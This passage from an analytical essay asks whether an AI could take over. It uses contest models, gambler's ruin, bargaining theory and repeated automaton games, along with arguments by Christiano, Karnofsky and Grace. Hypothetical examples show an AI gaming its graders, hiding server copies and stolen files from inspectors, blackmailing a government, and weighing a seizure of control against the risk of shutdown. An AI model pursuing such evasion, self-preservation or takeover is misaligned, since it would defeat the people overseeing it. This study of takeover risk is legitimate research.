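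Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, fears that training is also giving models a harmful aim. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia's article on the lectures that month. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model can do this without anything like ideal agency, because it only has to find what its graders overlook. But gaming a test is very different from taking over. A model aiming for a high score on its current task might plan only a few hours ahead, and control of a government would be useless to it unless it gained that control before the task was scored.

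### Many copies of a human-level system

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity through their numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Whoever trained the first human-level AI could therefore use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

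If training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy working at human speed uses 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, then the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. This number depends heavily on the size of the training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would give about 30,000 copies, which is the workforce of a large company.

On this argument, each copy could be as inconsistent as a person, and the strategic edge would come from so many copies working toward one end. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from an online guide to AI alignment, describes an extreme version, in which an AI adds perfectly coordinated copies of itself as more computing power becomes available. But running many copies depends partly on resources, because each copy needs hardware, which people own.

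Grace argues that the outcome of a takeover attempt probably depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it they devote to their own goals. If all of them together were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably could not take over. Von Neumann worked on the Manhattan Project, which still took a hundred thousand people several years. If the systems were together as capable as a million present-day civilisations, they probably could take over. In Karnofsky's scenario, if 300 million copies spent 99.9 per cent of their time on the work people gave them, the remaining time would equal the full-time labour of 300,000 copies.

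The human institutions opposing a takeover would also be using AI. Grace points out that an AI agent making art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist working with AI art tools in late 2022. Agents might keep a large advantage in fast-changing strategic situations, where passing work between a person and a tool takes too long. Much of a takeover attempt would be fast-changing in this way, though the months of preparation before it would not.

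Being slightly better than an opponent always helps in a contest, but the opponent can improve too. An advantage in persuasion or planning might last only until the government bought a similar system. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with the courts working much as they did before.

### Why corporations have not taken over

Corporations already do things that no individual could, and they pursue goals of their own. If outdoing people were enough to take over, one of them might have done so by now. Grace tests the standard case for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" at each step. Corporations tend to be goal-directed because this is economically valuable. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and one that cared only about revenue might prosper for a while and then use its influence in ways that plainly harmed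 society. Corporations are also far more intelligent than individuals, so the argument implies that they will gain power until they control the future. Yet people generally regard the harm that corporations do as manageable, not as a threat to human survival.

Grace expects defenders of the argument to answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations are not smart enough or not coherent enough. But then the argument has to include these conditions and show that AI systems, unlike corporations, will meet them.

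According to Arbital, a corporation is far better than any individual at work that many people can do side by side. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player, and the world champion would have won. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won his game against "the World".

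Corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, according to Arbital. Companies are usually worse at strategy than their cleverest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can combine many people's forecasts, but nobody has found a comparable way to combine their strategic judgement. A corporation also thinks no faster than its members, because hiring a second person does not speed up the first.

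Each corporation also faces rivals of its own size, larger alliances, governments, an opinionated public and trading partners it depends on. The people in these groups think just as fast as the corporation's own staff and plan at least as well. Much of the pressure falls on managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit, while the managers who arranged it would risk prison. There are also limits to what employees will do for a company. Arbital notes that even a tobacco company's staff might balk at a plan that would turn them into paperclips.

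Sohl-Dickstein was less sure that corporations are poor strategists. The survey's raters tended to place them above individuals, and Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a company's internal rules might direct many people toward a more coherent goal than any of them could pursue alone. If so, the failure of corporations to take over is better evidence that outdoing individuals is not enough. The English East India Company is a partial exception, since it came to rule much of India with its own army. But this was not a takeover in the sense used here, because the British government ended the company's rule in 1858.

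Arbital's reply explains why corporations have not taken control, but it also limits what anyone can learn from them. If no corporation has ever been a better strategist than the people around it, the history of corporations doesn't show what would happen against an opponent that was a better strategist. That history does show that a huge advantage in work such as designing airliners does not by itself bring control of the future.

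The reply also lends little support to the idea that a modest edge would be enough. The advantages that Arbital attributes to a hostile AI include acting before humans can react and using tactics nobody has imagined. The AI might also master protein folding and design its own organisms, which would overcome its initial lack of resources and let it ignore its opponents' bargaining power. An AI with all these advantages could win without being an ideal agent, but its edge would be enormous.

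A harder case is an AI whose strategic judgement only equals that of the best people, but which thinks faster than they do and can copy itself. No corporation can do either, so the corporate record is not evidence that such an AI would fail to take over. Much would then depend on whether the AI, like a corporation, had rivals as capable as itself. Arbital suggests that it might not, because a project two months behind could become unable to catch up if the leading AI improved itself fast enough. If the leader improved slowly enough for rivals to keep up, its position would be much closer to a corporation's, since it would face competing AIs and governments that could use one AI against another.

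## The view that better strategy cannot make up for missing resources

On this view, even an AI that outthinks every ministry could not take over, because it would have to act through servers, bank accounts and people that others control. The claim is quantitative. It holds that a modest strategic advantage is worth less than the resources an AI would lack. Simple models of conflict can be used to estimate this trade-off, but their results differ widely.

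### Power borrowed from a society

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the intelligence behind Bob's power is other people's, saved up over generations. Banks and instant messaging also help him coordinate with strangers. Someone twice as clever as anyone else alive would get a larger share of the technology everyone else buys, not technology twice as good.

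An AI would draw on the same stock, perhaps on worse terms than people do. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. But a factory contains the work of people who never wrote down what they knew, and only its owner can use it. What people can do with their knowledge also depends on whether others employ them, pay them, trust them and count them as citizens. The shipping AI has no such standing. The company keeps the profit from its work, and if a court finds the servers it rented under a false name, the AI cannot sue to get them back. It might still gain a little influence through its work. An AI that writes advertisements, for example, could choose wording that also serves its own ends.

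Grace sees no reason to expect intelligence to win out over money, allies and social standing in the long run. Elephants, though smarter than gnats, do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace answers the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much by noting that human abilities vary a great deal, with about 2,000 rating points separating the best chess players from the worst. Still, the income figures are weak evidence about a contest in which one side ignores the law, because they come from peaceful economies where the law stops clever people from taking what others own.

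### Tools, and tasks with little room to improve

People would also have their own AI tools, which help most when there is time to use them. In Grace's example, someone who multiplies quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries, but has little advantage in a large financial decision, because anyone would use a calculator for that. Similarly, a cabinet deciding whether to disconnect the shipping AI can take an afternoon to consult its own AI tools.

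Some tasks can't be done much better than people already do them. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a competent human. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. There is also a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system. If persuasion or long-range planning is like this, a far more intelligent AI would be only slightly better at it than people are.

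But Grace concedes that further improvement keeps helping in competitive tasks, because the better player wins however good both are. Grace adds that the winner of a zero-sum contest gains only what the loser already had. That limit offers little comfort about takeover, because an AI would be trying to take control of the future, which people already have.

Most of these arguments concern an AI slightly more capable than one person. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that developers will not stop there, because competition keeps making the objectives harder. Once one party has an AI that places election advertisements superbly, its rival needs one that can beat it. They argue that a system will at some point be able to overpower humanity, and that this depends on whether there is room for improvement at taking over, not at most tasks.

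One reader objected that the level of capability needed for a takeover would also rise as people learned to control AI systems and used some to monitor others. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire started with 168 soldiers, and a much smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. One of the two replied that AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. Either way, the reply to Grace depends on an advantage that eventually becomes very large, so it leaves her doubts about a modest advantage mostly unanswered.

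### What an edge is worth in a single contest

Economists describe conflict with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort or resources into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses a standard version that depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, and notes that a multiplier can make one side's effort more effective. If the AI has resources x, the government has resources y, and a is the AI's strategic edge, then

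AI's chance of winning = (ax)^r / ((ax)^r + y^r)

An edge of a = 2 means the AI gets twice as much out of each dollar or server as the government does. The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is. When r is low, luck matters a lot and the weaker side often wins. As r grows, the stronger side wins more reliably.

Suppose the AI has one tenth of the government's resources.

| AI's strategic edge (a) | Chance at r = 0.5 | Chance at r = 1 | Chance at r = 3 |
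| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (none) | 24% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 59% | 67% | 89% |

An AI that uses its resources twice as well as the government still loses five times in six at r = 1, and more than 99 times in a hundred at r = 3. To reach even odds, it must use them ten times as well, which exactly offsets having a tenth of the resources. With a smaller edge, its chances are better when confusion and luck affect the outcome, and worse in a decisive test of strength.

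The AI's chances also depend on whether it is attacking or defending. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a version that gives extra weight to one side, usually the defender. If the government's effort counts three times as much as the AI's, the AI's 17 per cent falls to about 6 per cent. The AI could gain the defender's advantage by hiding copies of itself in several countries, because the government would then have to search for them.

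Hirshleifer's own proposal was a formula that depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts:

AI's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − ax)))

Here k plays a role like that of r. Hirshleifer thought this formula suited conflicts with hiding places, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. Those conditions seem similar to hunting for an AI across the world's data centres. With k = 0.04 and 10 units against 100, an edge of 2 raises the AI's chance only from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent, because doubling the effect of 10 units adds 10 units, which is small beside a gap of 90. Even an AI that commits no resources has a 1.8 per cent chance.

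Under the difference formula, giving up can be the best response. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units of effort, while the second commits none and keeps roughly 7 per cent of the prize. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that such a contest has a single equilibrium, which is peace, submission, insurgency or war. Under the ratio formula, neither peace nor submission is possible, because when one side commits nothing, the other can win everything with the smallest effort.

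No one has measured a or r for a conflict between an AI and a state, so the percentages in the table are illustrations. The formula also treats strategy as a multiplier on what the AI owns. That fits an AI that spends its money more wisely than the government, but it fits poorly if the AI has arranged the port's contracts so that disconnecting the AI halts the cranes, because it has turned some of the government's resources against the government. Total wealth can also mislead because a state might have a thousand times the AI's resources but be able to use only a small part of them against a data centre abroad.

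### When the poorer side gains ground

The formula takes each side's effort as given, but a poor side may fight harder than a rich one. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer combatants often improve their position for this reason. The rich side has more to gain from ordinary production, so it puts a smaller share of its resources into the struggle.

*The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022), which reconstructs the model in computer code, sets out the equations. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. All output goes into a common pool, which the two sides share according to the ratio formula with no strategic edge. If the AI has 10 units, the government has 100, and each unit put into production yields one unit of output, then at r = 1 the AI does best to put all 10 units into fighting. The government does best to put in only about 23, since each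 further unit put into fighting shrinks the pool. The AI therefore gets 10/33 of the output, or about 30 per cent, although it started with 9 per cent of the resources. With a strategic edge of 2, its share rises to about 41 per cent.

This works only while conflict is fairly indecisive. At r = 3 the AI ends up with about 9 per cent, the share it started with, and at r = 4 with about 6 per cent.

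Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, found support for the effect in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people. Most choices were close to the model's equilibrium, although people who faced the same partner for many rounds drifted towards cooperation. The paper also cites Vietnam as a case of a small nation defeating a larger one.

Vietnam also shows how far this is from a takeover, since North Vietnam won control of the South but not of the United States. In the model, the government likewise keeps 70 per cent of the output, and the AI produces nothing and depends on what the government makes. The model also assumes that the government cannot confiscate the AI's original 10 units and that it cares only about income. A government that believed it was fighting for its survival would have good reason to commit far more than 23 of its 100 units.

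### Winning a little at a time

A takeover might instead consist of many small contests, none of them decisive. The gambler's ruin problem in mathematics models this kind of contest. Two players hold N units between them. In each round, the challenger wins one unit from the opponent with probability w and otherwise loses one. Play continues until one player has all N units.

Let P(i) be the challenger's chance of ending up with everything when it currently holds i units. After the next round it will hold either one more or one fewer, so

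P(i) = w P(i + 1) + (1 − w) P(i − 1).

Rearranging this gives

P(i + 1) − P(i) = ρ (P(i) − P(i − 1)), where ρ = (1 − w)/w.

Each extra unit therefore adds ρ times as much to the challenger's chances as the unit before it. A player with nothing has lost, so P(0) = 0, and a player with everything has won, so P(N) = 1. Adding up the steps between them gives

P(i) = (1 − ρ^i) / (1 − ρ^N).

At even odds, each unit adds the same amount to the chance, which is i/N. The results below are for a challenger that starts with 10 of 100 units.

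| Chance of winning each round | Chance of winning everything, one unit at stake | Chance of winning everything, ten units at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 34% | 12% |
| 55% | 87% | 21% |

A one-point advantage in each round more than triples the challenger's chance of winning, and a five-point advantage, which is still modest, makes it the strong favourite despite its lack of resources. But when the stakes are ten times larger, losing the first round ruins the challenger, so it often has too few rounds for its skill to matter.

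The opponent's wealth hardly matters when the stakes are small. If the challenger has 10 units and wins 55 per cent of rounds, its chance of winning everything remains 87 per cent even if the opponent has 990 units instead of 90. The challenger's own wealth matters more, because it determines how many losses the challenger can survive. If it starts with one unit, it wins everything about 18 per cent of the time.

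The two models give such different results because they make different assumptions about how much each side can commit to a round. In gambler's ruin, the players contest one unit at a time while the government's other 89 go unused. If both sides commit equal resources to every round and r = 1, an AI with an edge of only 1.22 wins 55 per cent of them. If the government can instead commit ten times the AI's resources to every round, an AI with an edge of 2 wins just 17 per cent, and its ruin is practically certain. An AI with few resources and a small edge therefore needs many small encounters, and a government that suspects it is being outplayed should try to force a few large ones.

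### Playing against a state

Gambler's ruin assumes that the rounds are independent, that the winner keeps its gains, and that the opponent neither adapts nor stops the game. These assumptions are often close to true in financial markets. A trading AI can make thousands of small bets, each against someone who knows nothing about the previous bet, and a slightly better forecast earns money over time, although the profits belong to the company that runs the AI.

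Against a state, rounds are not independent if losing one can lead to an investigation that makes the next ten harder to win. The shipping AI lost more than one unit when its expense report revealed all the servers at once. The AI also may not keep what it wins, since a state can freeze accounts, cancel contracts and seize hardware. Some gains are harder to take back, such as stolen files or copies of the AI running in a country that refuses to cooperate.

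The state can also adapt to the AI's methods and, more importantly, end the game. If the AI has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, the game lasts about 770 rounds on average. Suppose the state also has a one in a thousand chance each round of discovering the scheme and shutting it down for good. The AI's chance of winning everything then falls from 87 to 38 per cent. Even a state that plays poorly can stop the AI this way, because it needs to discover the scheme only once.

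In the model, the challenger's opponent never earns anything, but a government that loses a thousand servers this year can buy more with next year's taxes. On the other hand, the model keeps the challenger's skill fixed, while an AI might improve between rounds.

So gambler's ruin describes well how an AI could get rich or gain influence unopposed, but it fits much less well once a state understands that it is in a contest. It is unclear how much an AI could win before then.

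### When an attempt is worth making

An AI that expected to lose might not try to take over. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this decision for an AI whose goals give it no reason to avoid harming people. The AI values its first period of operation at 1 and each later period at γ times the one before it. While people control it, they shut it down permanently with probability h in each period. If the AI seizes control, it loses C once and then runs forever.

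Value of cooperating = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

Value of seizing control = γ/(1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the AI attacks if the cost C is below about 49. With γ = 0.9 and h = 0.1, it attacks only if C is below 3.7. With γ and h both at 0.5, it never attacks, even if C is zero, because it gives too little weight to the future.

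Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, which leaves out the question of resources. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability p, that failure yields nothing, and that any attempt reduces the AI's payoff by C. Then the patient AI should attack only if 99p − C is greater than about 50. This requires at least a 51 per cent chance of success if C is 0 and 61 per cent if C is 10, so an AI with a 17 per cent chance should not attack the government.

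If people never shut the AI down, cooperating is worth 100 and the AI has no reason to fight, however small its losses from fighting would be. A government could remove the motive by promising never to switch the AI off, if the AI believed the promise. But the government would be giving up part of the control it wanted to protect.

Saklakov then adds a government that can strike first. Peace can last if the AI would lose by attacking, but not if it would lose nothing, because then the government cannot safely trust it. This conclusion assumes that both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. Saklakov notes that working out an advanced AI's incentives may take an impractical amount of computation.

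The AI in this model is close to an ideal agent, since it maximises a single sum over an unlimited future. But it can make large errors and still reach the same decision. If attacking has no cost, it is worth 99 and cooperating is worth 50, so an AI that misjudged both numbers by a quarter would still attack. Changes in its patience matter more. At h = 0.01, an AI with γ = 0.99 wants to attack, while one with γ = 0.9 would rather cooperate even if attacking had no cost. If patience varied between copies of an AI, some would favour a takeover and others oppose it.

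### Settling instead of fighting

Most conflicts end without a war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses this fact to ask when an AI and humanity would fail to reach a deal. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, because he thinks a vastly stronger AI would have no need to bargain.

Let the two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the pot. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the government. Both prefer a settlement in which the AI's share lies between

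p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

For example, if the AI has a 17 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, any settlement that gives the AI between 13 and 33 per cent of the pot is better for both sides than fighting. Because the government would rather avoid the damage, an AI that would probably lose a war can still get part of the pot, but not all of it.

Bargaining breaks down if the two sides disagree too much about who would win a war. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the government's estimate of that chance by more than 25 percentage points. Goldstein thinks large disagreements are likely because nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory, there have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from,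 and both sides may bluff. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see nothing to bargain about.

An AI that is growing stronger creates another difficulty, even when everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose the AI has a 17 per cent chance of winning this year but will have a 60 per cent chance from next year on, and whoever wins a war keeps what is left of the pot every year afterwards. From next year, the AI will accept no less than 48 per cent, which leaves the government with at most 52. Over four years, the government can get at most 1 + 3 × 0.52 = 2.56 by settling, even if the AI gives up everything in the first year. If it fights now, it can expect 4 × 0.67 = 2.67. The AI would promise to ask for less later, but nothing would make it keep the promise. Garfinkel and Skaperdas similarly argue that in human wars, a side that cares more about the future can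 have more reason to fight today.

Some disputes between the AI and the government are over things that would change the balance of power between them. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein doubts that the two sides could easily compromise on either.

A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both attack without limit. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, it makes sense for a side to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

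Goldstein assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, and presents this as a worst case in which war can break out even though nobody blunders. Real institutions could do worse. A cabinet may reject every settlement because there is always a majority that prefers another one, and an AI whose copies want different things cannot promise that they will all keep a deal. But a government that decides slowly could also miss the chance to start an early war that would be rational on these assumptions. An AI that is weak now and growing quickly would gain more from this delay than from any concession, since it could gather the resources it lacks while the government decides.

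## When greater memory and computing power win a repeated game

The contest formulas multiply an AI's resources by its strategic edge but don't show where that edge comes from. One possible source is memory. If a government and an AI play the same game many times, the side that remembers more and can follow a more complicated plan may learn to predict the other's next move. Game theorists have worked out how large this advantage must be to win simple games, and the answer depends heavily on whether the weaker side can choose at random.

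### A ministry with two states

A finite automaton is a strategy with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a table gives the next state for every move the opponent might make. The size of an automaton is its number of states, which measures how much the player can remember.

In the inspection game from earlier, a version of matching pennies, an AI hides stolen files in North or South each round and a government ministry inspects one of the two sites. The ministry might follow a two-state rule, starting in North, returning to the same site whenever it finds the files, and switching sites whenever it finds nothing. The AI can then win every round by starting in South and alternating between the sites, because each failed inspection sends the inspectors to the site the files have just left.

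Now suppose the AI doesn't know whether it faces this ministry or a lazier one that always inspects North. Three states are enough to beat both:

1. Hide the files in South, then go to state 2.
2. Hide the files in North. If the inspectors go to South, return to state 1. If they go to North, go to state 3.
3. Hide the files in South from now on.

Against the first ministry, the AI alternates between states 1 and 2 and never loses. Against the second, it loses in the second round and wins every other round. No two-state AI can do as well against both, because it would have only one state for hiding files in South. In that state, after seeing the inspectors go to North, it would need to move the files against the first ministry and leave them in South against the second.

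The number of possible opponents grows quickly with the number of states. With the starting state fixed, there are 64 ways to build a two-state automaton for this game and about 10²³ ways to build a ten-state one, although many of them behave identically.

### An opponent with unlimited memory

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied repeated games between a finite automaton and an opponent with no limit on the complexity of its strategies. They proved that in a zero-sum game, the unlimited player has a strategy that pushes the automaton's long-run average payoff down to the most the automaton can guarantee itself without random choices, because its moves follow a fixed table. In matching pennies this payoff is −1, so the ministry ends up losing practically every round, however many states it has.

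Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe a simple way to win at matching pennies, even against many programs more powerful than finite automata. The AI lists every strategy the ministry might be using. It assumes the ministry is using the first and plays the winning reply. Whenever it loses a round, it moves to the next strategy. If the ministry's real strategy is number 1,000, the AI loses at most 999 rounds and wins all the others.

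The list could be extremely long, but Fortnow and Whang also found a much faster method for finite automata. The AI plays a test sequence and uses the ministry's response to guess which state the ministry is in. For each response, it builds a series of moves that has won from that point. If the series later fails, two states must have produced the same response, so the AI lengthens the test to tell them apart. A ten-state ministry has 45 pairs of states, so the AI lengthens the test at most 45 times. In general, the number of rounds it needs grows only as a power of the number of states.

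A government can limit the damage if it has a safe option. Suppose it can also disconnect both sites, for a payoff of −0.3 a round wherever the files are. Its security level without random choices then rises from −1 to −0.3, and even an opponent with unlimited memory cannot push its average payoff below that. A government that chooses a site by tossing a fair coin still does better, with an average payoff of 0.

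### How a weaker player can blackmail a stronger one

Greater memory can be a disadvantage when the game is not zero-sum. The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever automaton it faces. Roughly, it works out how the automaton behaves and then makes the most profitable reply. But according to Gilboa and Samet, the weaker player can sometimes "blackmail" the stronger one by choosing an automaton to which the most profitable reply suits the weaker player.

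Suppose a government and an AI have a truce, which each side can honour or break every week. If both honour it, each gets 3. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that side gets 4 and the other gets 0. Fortnow and Whang use these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The government follows a fixed rule with three states, starting with "Demand".

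| Government's state | Government's move | Next state if the AI honours the truce | Next state if the AI breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | Break | Reward | Demand |
| Reward | Honour | Demand | Penalty |
| Penalty | Break | Demand | Penalty |

If the AI always breaks the truce, it gets 1 a week. If it always honours the truce, it gets 0 and 3 in alternate weeks, an average of 1.5. It could also honour the truce in the Demand state and break it in the Reward state, but then it would have to honour the truce in the Penalty state to get back to Demand. It would get 0, 4 and 0 over those three weeks, an average of about 1.33.

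The AI therefore does best by honouring the truce every week, even though the government breaks it every other week. The government averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get if both sides always honoured the truce. Although the AI has worked out the government's rule perfectly and chosen the best reply, it gets less than half as much as the government.

The government gains from being unable to change its policy. If ministers could reconsider it every week, the AI might refuse to pay, hoping that they would soon prefer a fair truce worth 3 a week to a conflict worth 1. A fixed rule gives the AI no reason to hope for this, and a law that ministers can't easily repeal might serve the same purpose. The rule works only if the AI knows about it or can discover it. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2013) studies the advantages of following rules of thumb when an opponent may observe that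 one is doing so.

The AI could use the same trick. It might set up a simple program that damages the port's software every other week and stops only while the government leaves its servers alone. If the AI could no longer alter the program, the government would be in the position of the clever player, able to choose its response but not to bargain. Limited intelligence can strengthen either side's negotiating position, but getting better terms in a truce is far short of controlling the future.

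Gilboa and Samet's result about the dominant strategy covers only connected automata, which can get from any state to any other. The truce rule is connected, since the government always gives the AI another chance. A strategy that punishes an early move forever is not connected, and Fortnow and Whang call it "vengeful". Against a vengeful government, an AI that breaks the truce once to see what happens may never be able to restore it, so no single strategy is best against every possible government.

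Even a forgiving automaton can be hard to learn. In one of Fortnow and Whang's examples, a player always betrays its opponent until the opponent makes a particular sequence of moves, which works like a password. An automaton needs only eleven states to require a ten-move password. But however the AI searches, some ten-move password will remain untried after 1,024 rounds, which is almost 20 years of weekly decisions. A blackmailer therefore needs a demand that its opponent can easily discover.

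Passwords don't work in matching pennies because a win is worth the same to the AI whichever site the government inspects, so the government has no special reward to withhold. This is why an AI can learn to beat a finite automaton much faster in matching pennies than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### How much larger the stronger player must be

No real AI has unlimited memory. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied repeated zero-sum games in which each side uses an automaton with a limited number of states and may choose that automaton at random before play begins. As both sides' numbers of states grow, the larger side's advantage disappears if its number is only a fixed power of the smaller side's, such as the square or the tenth power. In matching pennies, the result approaches an even contest.

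More exactly, if the government has n states and the AI has m, the advantage disappears whenever

ln(m)/n → 0 as n grows.

The AI must therefore be exponentially larger than the government to keep a lasting advantage.

The government can protect itself by tossing a coin n times before the game and writing down the results. It then inspects the sites in the listed order, starting again at the top whenever it reaches the end. This strategy needs one state for each entry.

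Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a short proof that this works. When the government starts its list again, the AI is in one of its m states. Each state fixes a method for guessing the next n inspections, and a method chosen without knowledge of the coin tosses will probably guess about half of them correctly. The AI does well only if at least one of its m methods happens to suit the government's list.

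For example, suppose the government's list has 1,000 entries and the AI has a million states. The probability that a given method correctly predicts at least 600 of the 1,000 inspections is at most about two in a billion, so the probability that any of the million methods does so is at most about 0.2 per cent. If none does, the AI gains almost nothing from having a thousand times as many states as the government, because it wins less than 60 per cent of the rounds in every cycle, no matter how long the game lasts.

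To be sure of winning, the AI must have enough states to beat whatever automaton the government draws. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Ben-Porath (1991) showed how to build such a machine. It works through the possible opponents one at a time. Whenever the government makes a move that rules out all the opponents considered so far, the machine switches to a part designed for one that is consistent with the government's moves. This design would need more than 10⁶⁰ states to beat every 20-state automaton at matching pennies.

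In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) studied matching pennies, there called odds and evens. He proved that a single automaton with about 2ⁿ states, times some power of n, can beat every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds. An automaton with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ states cannot do this. For n = 20, 2ⁿ is about a million. Makarov later added a note that an anonymous reviewer had pointed out earlier work proving all the main results in a more general form.

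In *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008), Neyman and Spencer found the same threshold when both sides choose their automata at random. In matching pennies, an AI with more than 2.001ⁿ states can in effect predict the government's moves when n is large. With 1.999ⁿ states it does nearly as well, so there is no sudden change at 2ⁿ. They left open how much the AI gains with far fewer states, such as 1.1ⁿ.

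Choosing an automaton at random protects the government against an AI with a million states but not against one with unlimited memory, so this protection does not contradict Gilboa and Samet's result. The coin tosses only hide which list of inspections the government has chosen. Once play begins, the list repeats, and an AI with unlimited memory can record it and win from then on. An AI with a million states sees the same inspections but cannot keep track of enough of them to do this.

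Tossing a coin before each inspection would protect the government against both opponents, because they could learn nothing about the next inspection from past ones. Gilboa and Samet's result doesn't cover this case, since their finite automata make no random choices during play. Neyman notes that the theory of two-player zero-sum games becomes trivial if automata can randomise during play. In matching pennies, a government that tosses a coin before each inspection needs only one state.

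A player with more memory can also protect itself without randomising. Neyman shows that against an opponent with m states, a player with many more than m log m states can play a fixed sequence of moves and do about as well as it would by randomising, because the sequence is effectively random to the opponent. Defence therefore takes much less extra memory than attack.

The word "exponential" can make the government seem safer than it is, because a computer with only n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. An AI needs slightly more than 1,000 bits, about as much as a few lines of text, to record a list of 1,000 inspections. The government needs far fewer states because it only has to keep its place in a list that someone has already written. Almost any modern computer could beat a ministry that reused such a list for long enough.

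But a government with a computer could avoid repeating itself. A machine with 100 bits of working memory has about 10³⁰ states and could produce a sequence that did not repeat for that many rounds. An AI could not record the whole cycle, so it would have to find a pattern in the part it had seen. Its success would depend on how well the government's program hid the pattern.

### Players of nearly equal power

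Two competing AI systems, or an AI and a government that uses a similar one, might have almost the same computing power. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) considers this case with a simpler model. Each player commits in advance to repeating a fixed sequence of moves forever, regardless of what the other does. The length of that sequence represents the player's computing power.

Two such players can come as close as they like to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing its sequence, if they have slightly different power and must use all of it. This holds for any two-player game with finitely many moves, provided that both players are powerful enough. If their power is exactly equal, there are games in which they cannot get arbitrarily close to equilibrium.

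Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the player who wins when the coins match repeats heads, tails, and the other repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, every move in the first sequence meets every move in the second exactly once, so neither player can line up its moves with the other's, and each wins three rounds. The first player could win four of the six by always playing tails, but the possible gain shrinks toward zero as the sequences get longer.

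If both sequences have the same length, each move in one is always played against the same move in the other. Whichever player wins half the rounds or fewer could have won every round with a different sequence. One player therefore always has a reason to change, so no pair of sequences is stable.

Li and Deng then let players use less than their full power, and find that matching pennies has no equilibrium, whatever the players' relative power. Suppose the AI uses the longer sequence. If it wins less than two thirds of the rounds, it could switch to a sequence as long as the government's and win them all. If it wins at least two thirds, the government could reverse each of its own moves and win at least two thirds. In either case, one player could win at least another third of all rounds by changing its sequence.

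In the paper, this continual adjustment represents trade, but it could equally describe a government and an AI that keep changing tactics. The paper gives little support to the idea that a slight lead in computing power decides a contest. When the players must use all their power, a slight difference lets them reach an equilibrium of matching pennies in which each wins about half the rounds. When they can use less, the player with a reason to change may be the stronger or the weaker one. The model also leaves out learning, which is how an AI would exploit a predictable ministry.

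### From automata to governments

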